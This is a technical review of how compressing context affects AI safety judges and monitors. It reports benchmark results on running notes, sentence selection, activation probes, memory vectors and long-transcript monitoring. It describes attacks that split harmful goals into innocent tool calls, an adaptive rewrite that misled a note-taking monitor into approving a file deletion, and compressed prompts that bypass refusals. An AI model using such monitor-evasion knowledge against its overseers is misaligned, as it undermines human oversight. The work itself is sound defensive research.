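The strongest published comparison between a running note and the full history comes from the ShadowMem paper itself. Wang and colleagues attacked an agent running on GPT-5.1 with STAC, which splits a harmful goal into tool calls that look innocent individually and then gets the agent to make each one. Attack success is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and benign utility is the share of harmless tasks that the agent still completes.

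| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | none |
| Raw history, untrained judge | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Raw history, trained judge | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Note, nothing trained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Note, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| Note, both components trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The trained note-based judge does better than the trained raw-history judge on both attacks and harmless tasks, and it costs less. The untrained version blocked everything, so it stopped every attack but was useless in practice. Training the manager as well as the judge helped, which suggests that writing a good note takes practice at the judge's task as well as general skill at summarising.

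These differences are based on few test cases. The attack rates in the table are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 test attacks. If so, the trained raw-history judge let through four and ShadowMem two. After training, 18 of the 88 harmless tasks remained for testing, so completion rates of 94.4% and 77.8% correspond to 17 and 14 tasks. Repeating ShadowMem's runs 15 times changed the results little, but the repeats used the same test cases and trained model, so they measure random variation and don't show how the system would do on other tasks.

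A second set of tests, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and attacks planted in web pages and messages, gave similar results. Attack success averaged 0.7% with ShadowMem and 5.4% with a trained judge that read the raw history. The agent completed 59.5% of the harmless tasks with ShadowMem and 51.4% with the trained judge, compared with 62.2% with no defence. ShadowMem stopped every attempt at the most persistent of these attacks, which spreads its instructions over several turns.

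It is less clear why the note helps. The STAC attacks averaged 3.43 turns and the longest had 24, and Wang and colleagues list longer runs as future work. A language model can process a raw history of this size without much difficulty, so avoiding extreme length is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The note also gives the judge a prior analysis of the pending action, which the raw-history judge didn't have. Giving the raw-history judge the same analysis could separate the benefit of a second opinion from the benefit of compression, but the published comparisons don't include that experiment.

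They do test how much compression the system can tolerate. With the length penalty doubled to λ = 2, attack success rose to 20.8%, above the 16.7% of the trained judge with the full history, and benign utility fell to 83.3%. With no penalty, the scores matched the standard version, but the system used 7,900 tokens. The note's contents also affected the results. Attack success rose from 8.3% to 20.8% when the manager had no list of attack patterns to look for. Without instructions to track the user's intent, it rose only to 12.5%, but benign utility fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, as one would expect if the judge could no longer tell which actions the user had wanted.

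A note also keeps the attacker's words away from the judge. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker access to the model's weights and had it compute a string meant to make the judge approve. Only 4.2% of attacks succeeded. The string went to the manager first, which tended to record it as a sign of an attack.

Plausible prose passes through more easily than gibberish. The success rate reached 25% when an AI coding agent could read the notes and the judge's reasons after each failure and rewrite the attack. In one attack, which aimed to delete a confidential document, the rewritten request explained in advance what the manager would find: the file was an outdated export, the approved copy was safe elsewhere, and the colleagues on its sharing list had already moved to the new version. The manager recorded these claims as context, and the judge approved the deletion. A judge with the full history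 might have believed the story too, because nothing in the record contradicted it.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently tested hierarchical summarisation in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They built CUAHarm, a set of 104 harmful tasks. Half require an agent to operate a computer, for instance to disable a firewall or add a hidden user with full control of the system. The other half are common malicious prompts, such as requests for fake news. The agents worked in an isolated environment for up to 15 steps, and automatic checks of the computer's final state showed whether they had succeeded.

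The standard monitor in this study read each action as it occurred, along with the task instruction and the agent's written reasoning. A task counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any step. Across four monitor models and nine agents, the monitor detected an average of 77% of the computer-use tasks. It did better on the common malicious prompts, where one request and one reply usually contain the whole case. The four monitor models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may well do better.

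Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's method, which summarizes each interaction and then reports on the whole pattern. Detection improved by up to 13%, and the gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The step-by-step monitor based on Claude 4 Sonnet had caught 40 of the 52 tasks, so the improvement is about five more tasks if the 13% is a relative gain, or about seven if it is in percentage points.

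This result is promising, but the test covered only one agent, two monitors and short runs. The larger problem is that every task in CUAHarm is harmful, so the reported score is unsafe recall alone, and a monitor that flagged everything would reach 100%. The score would rise if summaries helped the monitors detect the pattern behind the steps, but it would also rise if summaries just made them more likely to flag anything.

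Two examples from the same study show how much a monitor's verdict depends on the account that accompanies an agent's actions. In the first, an agent copied a user's pictures into an upload folder. The monitor classified this as harmless when it saw only the commands, but the instruction and the agent's reasoning revealed a covert theft. In the second, an agent overloaded a processor and shut the machine down. The monitor flagged the run when it saw only the commands, but classified it as a legitimate stress test when given the agent's own account of its work. A summary always includes an account of this kind, and any slant in it carries over into the judge's verdict.

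*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a comparison by Kale and colleagues (2025) of monitors that read the full transcript, read it in sequence, or process it hierarchically. In that comparison, the reading method made more difference than how much the researchers told the monitor, enough to let a weaker model monitor a stronger agent.

Summaries can help human reviewers too. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that summarises each action of an agent by its purpose, groups similar actions, and points a reviewer to groups that are unusually common in one model or one test. In one trial, the misbehaviour was copying a solution from a project's version history. A reviewer who followed the tool's ranking would reach the first case after about 3 actions, compared with 31 when the tool grouped the raw text instead of the summaries. The gains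 were smaller in two other trials, from 3 actions to 1 and from 8 to 4.

The summaries work by removing the names that make the same trick look different in different projects. In the running example, they would remove the customer and the address. This loss is acceptable because the reviewer can click on any point and read the original action.

### Keeping a way back to the original

Better instructions can reduce the damage from paraphrase. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of summarising live dialogue, uses prompts that tell the model to preserve names, technical terms and numbers verbatim, and to record "not that a topic was raised, but exactly what was said". With such a prompt, the summaries of turns 81 to 90 and 171 to 180 might both contain the address, and the merging model could match them. The summaries would be longer, though, because a web page can hold dozens of addresses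 and the summariser can't predict which one will matter.

Ordinary software can take over some of the record-keeping. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents, recommends restoring the user's words and measured facts verbatim after a summary. One option it describes is for the program to check the summary against a list of measured facts and request one correction if any are missing. A monitor could keep similar lists of the files the agent has opened, copied or renamed, and of who supplied each address. The list of file operations would connect the neutral file name at turn 180 with the customer's file at turn 12, regardless of what the language model had written down.

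Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, propose rules for the whole compression process. Their compressor breaks a conversation into small records, each holding one fact, decision or constraint. Each record also includes a link to its source passage, a confidence score, and an estimate of how much its loss would matter. They list the ways a record can go wrong: it can disappear, become vague, change its value, lose a "not", attach to the wrong object, revive a rejected decision, or state something that nobody said. The last category is the loss of a safety limit, such as when permission for defensive security work becomes permission for security work in general.

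For material that bears on safety, they set five rules:

- Never squeeze safety policies or system instructions into the shortest notation, unless a validated formal version exists.
- Give every safety-relevant record a source passage and a high importance score.
- Check for safety at four stages: the original text, the extracted records, the compressed version, and the text that a reader would reconstruct from it.
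- Where the extraction is uncertain, include the raw passage or don't compress.
- Write refusals and limits down as explicit facts, instead of merely leaving out the dangerous details.

The compressor falls back to raw text when confidence is low. If confidence is below 0.5 and the record matters, it keeps the whole original message. If confidence is below 0.7, it keeps the source passage beside the record. A safety flag from any one detector is enough to preserve both the record and its source, and disagreement between detectors counts in favour of keeping them. Trukhina and Vashkelis describe these thresholds as illustrative defaults that operators would have to tune.

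Their evidence is slight. They compressed five texts by hand and counted how many important items remained. Free prose cut the length by 68% and kept 61% of the items, while carefully structured prose cut it by 24% and kept all of them. They chose the items, wrote the compressed versions and did the scoring themselves, and they say this is not a benchmark. The texts were only 68 to 131 tokens long, and none of the tests involved a judge giving a safety verdict.

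In the running example, the rules would probably protect turn 12, because a privacy detector should flag a customer's file and preserve the link to its source. They would do less for turn 90. A low confidence score triggers the fallback, but the address gets no score if the extractor never makes a record of it. When the email comes up at turn 180, a monitor that still had the full log could search it for the recipient's address, find turn 90, and show that passage to the judge. This takes one text search and perhaps 1,000 extra tokens, and nobody has to predict at turn 90 that the address will matter.

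Giving a model access to the original text does not guarantee that it will use it well. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that no compaction strategy consistently beat ordinary summaries, including a "lossless" one that saved the agent's full earlier context to a file. Those tests measured agents doing tasks, not judges, but a judge would also have to decide when to look at the original. The rule that safety checks must cover the original text removes that choice, but it requires some judge to read the whole record, which gives up much of the saving that summaries were meant to provide.

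## Judging from shortened prompts and averaged activations

Summarizing requires running a language model, which takes time and can put false statements into the judge's input. Other compressors generate no new text. They delete most of the sentences, keep only the user's messages, or average numbers that a model has already computed while processing the input. These methods usually take much less computation, but each depends on an assumption about which parts of the input matter. The judge can lose evidence that doesn't fit the assumption, and the same compressor can help one safety check while harming another.

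### Selecting sentences

The vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that sits in front of a group of language models and decides which one should answer each request. Three small classifiers first check the prompt for its subject, for personal data such as credit card numbers, and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training. Long prompts slow the classifiers down, so Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU*, cut each prompt to about 512 tokens before classifying it. Their compressor splits the prompt into sentences and scores each one:

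score = 0.20 × centrality + 0.40 × position + 0.35 × rarity + 0.05 × novelty

Centrality is high for sentences that resemble many others. Position is 1 at either end of the prompt and falls to 0.5 in the middle. Rarity is high for sentences with words that are uncommon in the rest of the prompt, and novelty is high for sentences whose vocabulary is far from the prompt's average. The compressor always keeps the first three sentences and the last two. It then adds the highest-scoring remaining sentences until it reaches the limit, and restores the original order. Compression takes about 19 milliseconds for a 16,000-token prompt and cuts the jailbreak classifier's time from 127 milliseconds to 10.

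To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues built 384 prompts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens from eight Wikipedia articles. They planted personal data in 288 of them and a jailbreak phrase in 288, at the start, middle or end.

| Check | Full prompt | Shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subject identified correctly | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Personal data detected | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Jailbreak detected | 70.8% | 56.6% |

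The classifier must have made better use of the remaining text, since deleting sentences cannot add information. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to less dilution. A card number is a tiny part of a 16,000-token article but a noticeable part of 512 tokens. It is also easy to recognise without its surroundings, and a string of digits that appears nowhere else probably scores well on rarity.

They also report that the classifier detected personal data in shortened prompts 95.8% of the time when the data was at the start, 100% in the middle and 99.0% at the end. These figures conflict with the overall rate of 92.4%, because no weighted average of the three can fall below 95.8%. The paper does not explain the difference.

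Jailbreak detection fell by 14 points, or about 41 of the 288 prompts. Liu and colleagues had chosen the weights to keep sentences typical of the prompt's subject, and a jailbreak phrase in an encyclopedia article is not typical. Novelty was meant to protect such sentences, but Liu and colleagues gave it the lowest weight because a higher one pushed out sentences about the subject. Deleting sentences also removed context the classifier uses to recognise hostile intent. In a separate test, the planted phrase scored close to the classifier's threshold, so a small change in the input could reverse the verdict.

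The gains may be smaller than they look. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights on 384 Wikipedia-based cases, apparently the same ones they tested on. They also give no false-alarm rate for either safety check, so the classifier may have found more personal data partly by flagging more overall.

They consider the loss on jailbreaks acceptable because, in production, both safety checks receive the full prompt and only the subject check receives the shortened one. But their appendix describes all the router's classifiers as receiving only the shortened prompt, and the speed-up in the title comes from running all three that way. An operator who gives both safety checks the full prompt should expect a smaller speed-up.

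The method would be a poor fit for the agent that emails out a customer's file. That trajectory has 180,000 tokens, or about 9,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. The compressor ranks at most 500 sentences and samples evenly from longer texts, so the sentence with the outside address has about a 1 in 18 chance of being ranked. If ranked, it would get the lowest position score, because it appears at turn 90, halfway through the run. Liu and colleagues designed the compressor for prompts, where the instructions and the question usually come at the ends, and an agent's log has no such pattern.

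A compressor trained for security keeps different words from a general-purpose one. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep or drop each word of a prompt, using 221,000 examples whose shortened versions contained only what the user wanted. One jailbreak asks a chatbot to play a trader in a dystopian detective novel, and the compressor reduces it to the request for a plan to sell illegal goods online. In another example, the story around the request distracted a general-purpose compressor, but Li and colleagues did not test that compressor as a defence.

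SecurityLingua reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks against three older models from 35% to 1%. Those models were answering users, and they received the original prompt along with the extracted request. The result does not show how well a judge would do with the extracted request alone.

### Folding a conversation into one turn

A simpler compressor follows a fixed template. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) deletes the assistant's replies and puts the user's messages into a single block (M2S stands for "multi-turn to single-turn"). The template is a bulleted list, a numbered list, or a short piece of Python code that stores each message in a variable.

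Kim fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, and tested them on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn jailbreaks. The table shows unsafe recall, averaged over three training runs.

| Judge | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
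| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The lists cut the input by about 94%, from more than 3,000 tokens to about 175, and the code template cut it by about 91%. Compression improved recall in only one of the nine combinations, Qwen3Guard with the bulleted list. Nemotron's recall fell by at least 11 points and LlamaGuard's by at least 50.

Lost information cannot explain all these differences. The bulleted and numbered lists contain the same messages in the same order and differ only in the mark at the start of each line, so they have the same detection ceiling. Yet Qwen3Guard caught 93.8% of attacks with one and 33.6% with the other, a gap that must come from how the fine-tuned model handles the format. Training was also unstable. Nemotron's recall with the bulleted list was 42.6%, 70.0% and 90.1% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard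 on all three templates together, its recall with the bulleted list fell to 31.4%.

The best result, Qwen3Guard's on SafeDialBench, needs particular caution because there is no false-alarm rate for that benchmark, and the classifier may just have become more likely to flag any conversation. False-alarm rates are available for LlamaGuard on a smaller set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. One training run gave 98% recall and 1% to 2% false alarms, depending on the template. The same classifier's recall was about 24% on SafeDialBench, which suggests that it did not generalise to more varied attacks.

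Kim dropped the assistant's replies, assuming that hostile intent appears mainly in the user's messages, but acknowledges that a reply can matter, for example when the assistant begins to comply with a harmful request. The assumption often fails for agents. In the customer-file leak, the decisive evidence is all in the agent's actions and tool results, so all of it would be lost. The harmless run might even look more suspicious than the leak, because it is the only one in which the user asked the agent to send the file to an outside address.

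### Averaging activations

As a language model reads, it computes a list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them and judges whether the input is harmful. The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no cost. But an input of T tokens produces T lists of numbers, and a simple probe needs one. The simplest way to combine them is to take the mean:

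f(h) = (1/T) Σ h_t

Here h_t is the list of activations for token t. The probe multiplies each entry of the mean by a learned weight and adds the results, which is equivalent to scoring each token and averaging the scores. If one unsafe token scores 1 and the other T − 1 tokens score 0, the average is 1/T.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes the result as a signal drowned by noise. Harmless tokens do not all score 0. If their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average varies by about 0.1/√T, which shrinks more slowly than the signal, 1/T. At 100 tokens, the signal and the noise are both 0.01. At 10,000 tokens, the signal is 0.0001 and the noise is ten times as large.

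The Anthropic team's alternative was an exponential moving average (EMA). The probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1 and updates a running value:

EMA_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · EMA_(t−1), starting from EMA_0 = 0

The final score is the highest value that the EMA reaches. A single unsafe token with a score of 1 raises the EMA to 0.5, and it then falls to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The length of the rest of the input doesn't affect the peak.

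| Tokens in the input | Mean score, one unsafe token | Highest EMA, one unsafe token | Highest EMA, three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the exponential moving average (EMA) probe would ignore a single high score but catch a short unsafe passage. In tests on prompts about biological weapons, it performed better than a separate classifier that used about 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used about 9%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6%.

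Using the highest value makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because each extra token is another chance to trigger the probe. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, the probe would flag about 0.1% of harmless inputs at 1,000 tokens, 10% at 100,000 tokens and 63% at a million tokens.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained only short prompts and conversations, but some of the test prompts included whole code repositories and ran to about a million tokens. The multi-turn attacks in the test began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The last column of the table shows results for a probe that takes a weighted average of the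 scores in each ten-token window, using learned weights, and then uses the highest average.

| Test | Mean | EMA | Highest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

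On long prompts, replacing the mean with the EMA raises balanced accuracy from 50% to 92%. On multi-turn conversations, it lowers balanced accuracy from 64% to 60% because the EMA probe flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations. The highest-window probe does better on both, reaching 98% on long prompts and 81% on multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds without any long prompts, so other thresholds might give the EMA probe a better balance between false positives and missed harmful cases.

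The highest-window probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, but a ten-token window can carry information from outside it, because a token's activations also reflect the text before it. The activations at turn 180 of the customer-file leak, for example, could contain traces of turns 12 and 90. Those traces would help the probe only if the agent's model had itself connected the file, the web page and the email.

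Technical vocabulary may explain some of the false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens react to terms that legitimate biology questions share with dangerous ones. The paper's probe instead averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each. With false alarms fixed at 1%, this improved unsafe recall by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes. Because the windows overlap, a single passage of 23 tokens can supply all eight, so sparse evidence can still produce a high score.

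During training, He, Sel and colleagues also penalised scores that varied sharply between parts of an input. They applied the penalty only to harmless examples, because harm may be spread over separate passages, such as a request and a later elaboration. Detection got worse when they also applied it to harmful examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later production system, which uses a probe to decide which exchanges need closer reading. The probe learns from averages over 16 tokens and runs with an exponential moving average (EMA). In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that reads the text, and the system combined the two scores. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The larger classifier corrects many of the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the exchanges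 that the probe wrongly passes. The paper's probe comparisons also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, far short of the lengths at which Kramár and colleagues found the largest differences.

### Replacing the prompt with memory vectors

Another kind of compressor turns text into a short list of learned vectors, which a language model takes as input in place of the text. It is usually trained to produce vectors from which the original text can be reconstructed. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests that have been compressed this way. They compressed the entire request, whereas systems that use these compressors normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused. The ICAE compressor produces a fixed number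 of vectors, while the ARC compressor produces a number that depends on the length of the text.

| Model and compressor | Original text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

The models still understood the compressed requests. Llama-3.1 refused a request about blackmail in its original form but answered the compressed version with general strategies. Refusals also fell in every combination on HarmBench and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful prompts.

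To find out why, Nguyen and Lin trained a probe on uncompressed prompts to identify the direction in the models' activations that separates refusals from answers. Harmful prompts that the models refused scored high along this direction. After ICAE compression, the same prompts scored below zero, much like prompts that the models answer. The compressor had learned to preserve the text's meaning, but its training had not rewarded it for preserving the features that trigger a refusal.

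This applies to safety judges only by analogy, because the experiment tested models that answer requests. These models learn to refuse by training on ordinary text, and may not refuse when the same request arrives in another form. A judge only has to label the request, and its developers can train it on the compressed form.

Nguyen and Lin's partial repair suggests that the vectors still contained information about harm. They measured how the vectors changed when a prompt included a note that it violated safety guidelines, then added that change to the vectors of new prompts. A small classifier set the size of the change according to how likely it estimated each vector was to encode unsafe intent. On AdvBench, the strongest setting raised Mistral-7B v0.2's refusals from 20.4% to 81.2%, compared with 62.7% for uncompressed prompts. On their own test set, refusals of safe prompts stayed near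 zero.

That small classifier is in effect a judge that receives only the compressed version, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests well enough for the repair to work. The answering models therefore seem to have failed to use evidence that was still present. A judge trained only on text might fail in the same way, though one trained on such vectors, like TRACE's, might not. In either case, being able to reconstruct the text accurately is weak evidence that a judge will classify it correctly. An operator would have to measure missed cases and false alarms on the compressed input, separately for each kind of harm.

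## Judging the whole raw input

A raw-only judge avoids all of these losses, but it can still fail to use evidence in its input, which is the utilisation part of the shortfall. In experiments published in 2026, this failure became much more common as inputs grew. The increase occurred within a few thousand words for many dedicated classifiers, and over hundreds of thousands of tokens for the large general models that companies use as monitors.

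### Unsafe recall on longer texts

To measure the effect of length, Chen and colleagues took short texts already labelled safe or unsafe (the "needles") and hid each one in harmless filler (the "haystack"). The filler came from English Wikipedia, in pieces of up to 2,048 characters. They left out any piece that at least one of a group of safety classifiers flagged. The test has 30,400 texts at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, with the needle at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. Because the filler is harmless, each full text has the same correct label as its needle.

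The study tested 13 classifiers, two of them in both strict and loose modes, for a total of 15 configurations. Average unsafe recall fell by 50.1 points from the shortest texts to the longest, while average safe recall fell by only 1.3. The table shows five of the configurations, with the last column calculated from the two recalls.

| Judge | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | Balanced accuracy, 32,768 words |
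|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 74.4% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% | 64.4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% | 56.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% | 28.5% |

WildGuard scores below chance because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length were not valid verdicts, and the study counts invalid outputs as wrong. Four configurations produced a noticeable share of invalid outputs, and only those four lost safe recall as inputs got longer. Safe recall rose in the other 11, so the nearly flat average hides a drift towards calling everything safe. A lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the missed cases, but the published recalls are based only on verdicts, so they do not show how many.

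Judges did better when the needle was at the beginning or end of a prompt than when it was in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". The difference grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384 words. When judges checked a reply, they did clearly better only when the needle was at the beginning.

Other kinds of filler gave similar results. With six of the classifiers and a smaller sample, unsafe recall fell by 41 points when the filler was real chatbot conversation, 35 points when it was source code and 33 points when it was Chinese Wikipedia text. An agent's log is probably closer to chatbot conversation or source code than to Wikipedia text. The run in which an agent emails out a customer's file is roughly 135,000 words long, about four times as long as the longest text in this study.

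### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler makes the text longer and the unsafe part a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues separated these effects with a second set of texts that were equally long but filled entirely with copies of the unsafe needle.

| Test | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
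| Needle repeated to fill the text | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

If the fall in the second row measures the effect of length alone, length explains about a third of the fall in the first row and dilution explains the rest. This split is approximate because repetition keeps the unsafe share at 100% but also gives the judge hundreds of chances to notice the same passage, including at the favourable positions. A single long text on one harmful subject would not repeat itself this way, so the true effect of length could be larger than 17.9 points. A simpler comparison within the filler texts supports the conclusion that dilution matters. Judges caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts when the needle made up at least half of the prompt, but only 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

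Small additions can change verdicts too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) studied classifiers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system adds documents it has looked up to the user's request. Adding documents changed the verdict on 10.9% of requests on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across classifiers. On average, 72% of these changes were harmful requests that the classifier had flagged before but now missed. Robustness in one task did not predict robustness in another. Among the Llama Guard models, Llama Guard 4 was the least stable when checking requests and the most stable when checking replies.

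The content of the added text may matter more than its quantity. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well models look up a value stored under a given key, in contexts of 512 to 32,000 tokens. It filled the same positions with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. Performance fell mostly because of statements that gave the key a different value. A single such statement multiplied the loss (a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer) by 9 to 110.

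That result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that judges caught slightly more unsafe needles, by about 2 to 4 points, when the filler was on the same subject. But filler can share a subject without offering competing answers. A Wikipedia article on explosives does not contradict a request to build a bomb, and it may make the judge more likely to notice danger. An agent's log does contain competing answers. In the customer-file leak, the judge has to identify who supplied one address, and the log may hold hundreds of other addresses that users and colleagues supplied legitimately. Encyclopedia filler could therefore make the task easier than it would be in a real log.

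### From attention to the verdict

Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention. For each token, the model scores the other tokens it can draw on, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(score j) / Σ exp(score i)

Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the result. Every extra token adds to the sum in the softmax denominator, so filler reduces the weight on the evidence even if each filler token has a low score. Suppose one unsafe token scores 5 and every filler token scores 0. The unsafe token gets 60% of the weight among 100 filler tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000.

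Chen and colleagues measured how much attention six classifiers gave to a needle, an unsafe passage placed in filler text. They measured it at the last token of the input, where the model computes its verdict. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This was much less than the 128-fold increase in length, so the models concentrated on the needle to some extent, but not enough to make up for the added filler. When copies of the needle replaced the filler, attention on unsafe material rose with length.

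The next link in the chain is the output score. A classifier computes one score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and its verdict is the higher of the two. The margin is the difference:

margin = score(unsafe) − score(safe)

A margin of 2 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 that the text is unsafe, and a classifier passes any text with a margin below 0. In all six classifiers, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank as filler increased, and in several, the margin fell below 0 for many of these texts. Smaller margins were associated with less attention on the needle and with lower recall.

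Attention, margin and recall could all fall together because each depends on length, so Chen and colleagues statistically removed the effect of length across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. The remaining correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The researchers treat these results only as consistent with a chain from attention to margin to recall, because some other variable could still drive all three.

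For unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more, the researchers got stronger evidence by hiding parts of the input from the model's attention and comparing the results.

| Text visible to the judge | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the unsafe needle | 70.2% |
| The same amount of random filler | 24.0% |

This is the study's most direct evidence on compression. The judges did better with less text when it was the right text. Inputs in the middle and bottom rows are equally short, so shortening alone doesn't explain the improvement. A compressor that always kept the unsafe passage could in principle raise recall by 22 points without any change to the judge, but one that kept the wrong passages would lower it.

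In the bottom row, nothing unsafe remained visible, so the 24% are in effect false alarms on filler that several classifiers had already screened as safe. Hiding tokens may disturb a model in ways that an ordinary short text would not, and *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* warns against treating masked text as a baseline for length. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for safe needles shown alone. The researchers knew where each needle was because they had put it there, whereas a real compressor has to find the relevant passage first. In the customer-file leak, there is no single passage to find.

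### Large models reading agent transcripts

Dedicated classifiers are small, but a company could use a much stronger general model as its judge. In May 2026, Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested three such models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on the transcripts of coding agents. These transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In one test, the models missed a coding agent's subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of benign activity came first than when they read the original transcript alone.

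Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure the false-alarm rate more precisely. Comparing the same model across transcript lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Models detected obvious dangerous actions least often when the actions were in the middle of the transcript. One model, answering without extended reasoning, detected 5% of them when 500,000 benign tokens came before the dangerous part and 100,000 came after it. Detection by Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but by much less. Every dangerous action in these tests occupied a short stretch of the transcript, so the results provide little information about how well models detect dangerous behavior whose signs are spread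 over a whole run.

A judge can also become too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave seven Claude models transcripts in which an agent reads a user's email and pays her debts. Each model rated each transcript from 1 (not suspicious) to 5. In half of the transcripts, the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or using money from the wrong budget. The researchers subtracted the average rating of the good transcripts from the average rating of the matching bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this difference was close to zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, models sometimes rated the good transcripts as more suspicious than the bad ones.

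The full transcripts still contained the evidence. When one model first extracted the relevant facts into a ledger and a second judged only the ledger, the difference rose above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. But the comparison favours the ledger, because its extraction instructions were specific to each kind of violation, while the full-transcript judge had one general prompt. That prompt included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", although most of the violations were actions the user had not authorised. Some of the failure may therefore come from the judge's prompt rather than the length of the transcripts.

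Chen and colleagues' classifiers mostly drifted towards passing everything, and Yang and colleagues' monitors towards suspecting everyone. The two results are compatible, since a judge that can no longer find the evidence has to fall back on some default, and the default depends on its training and instructions. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this idea, for a language model that reads a full log and must approve or deny a request. With probability σ, the reader still has the link between the request and the relevant line of the log, and it decides as well as it would with a short log. Otherwise it decides by default. Its overall denial rate is

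q = q_z + (q_c − q_z) · σ

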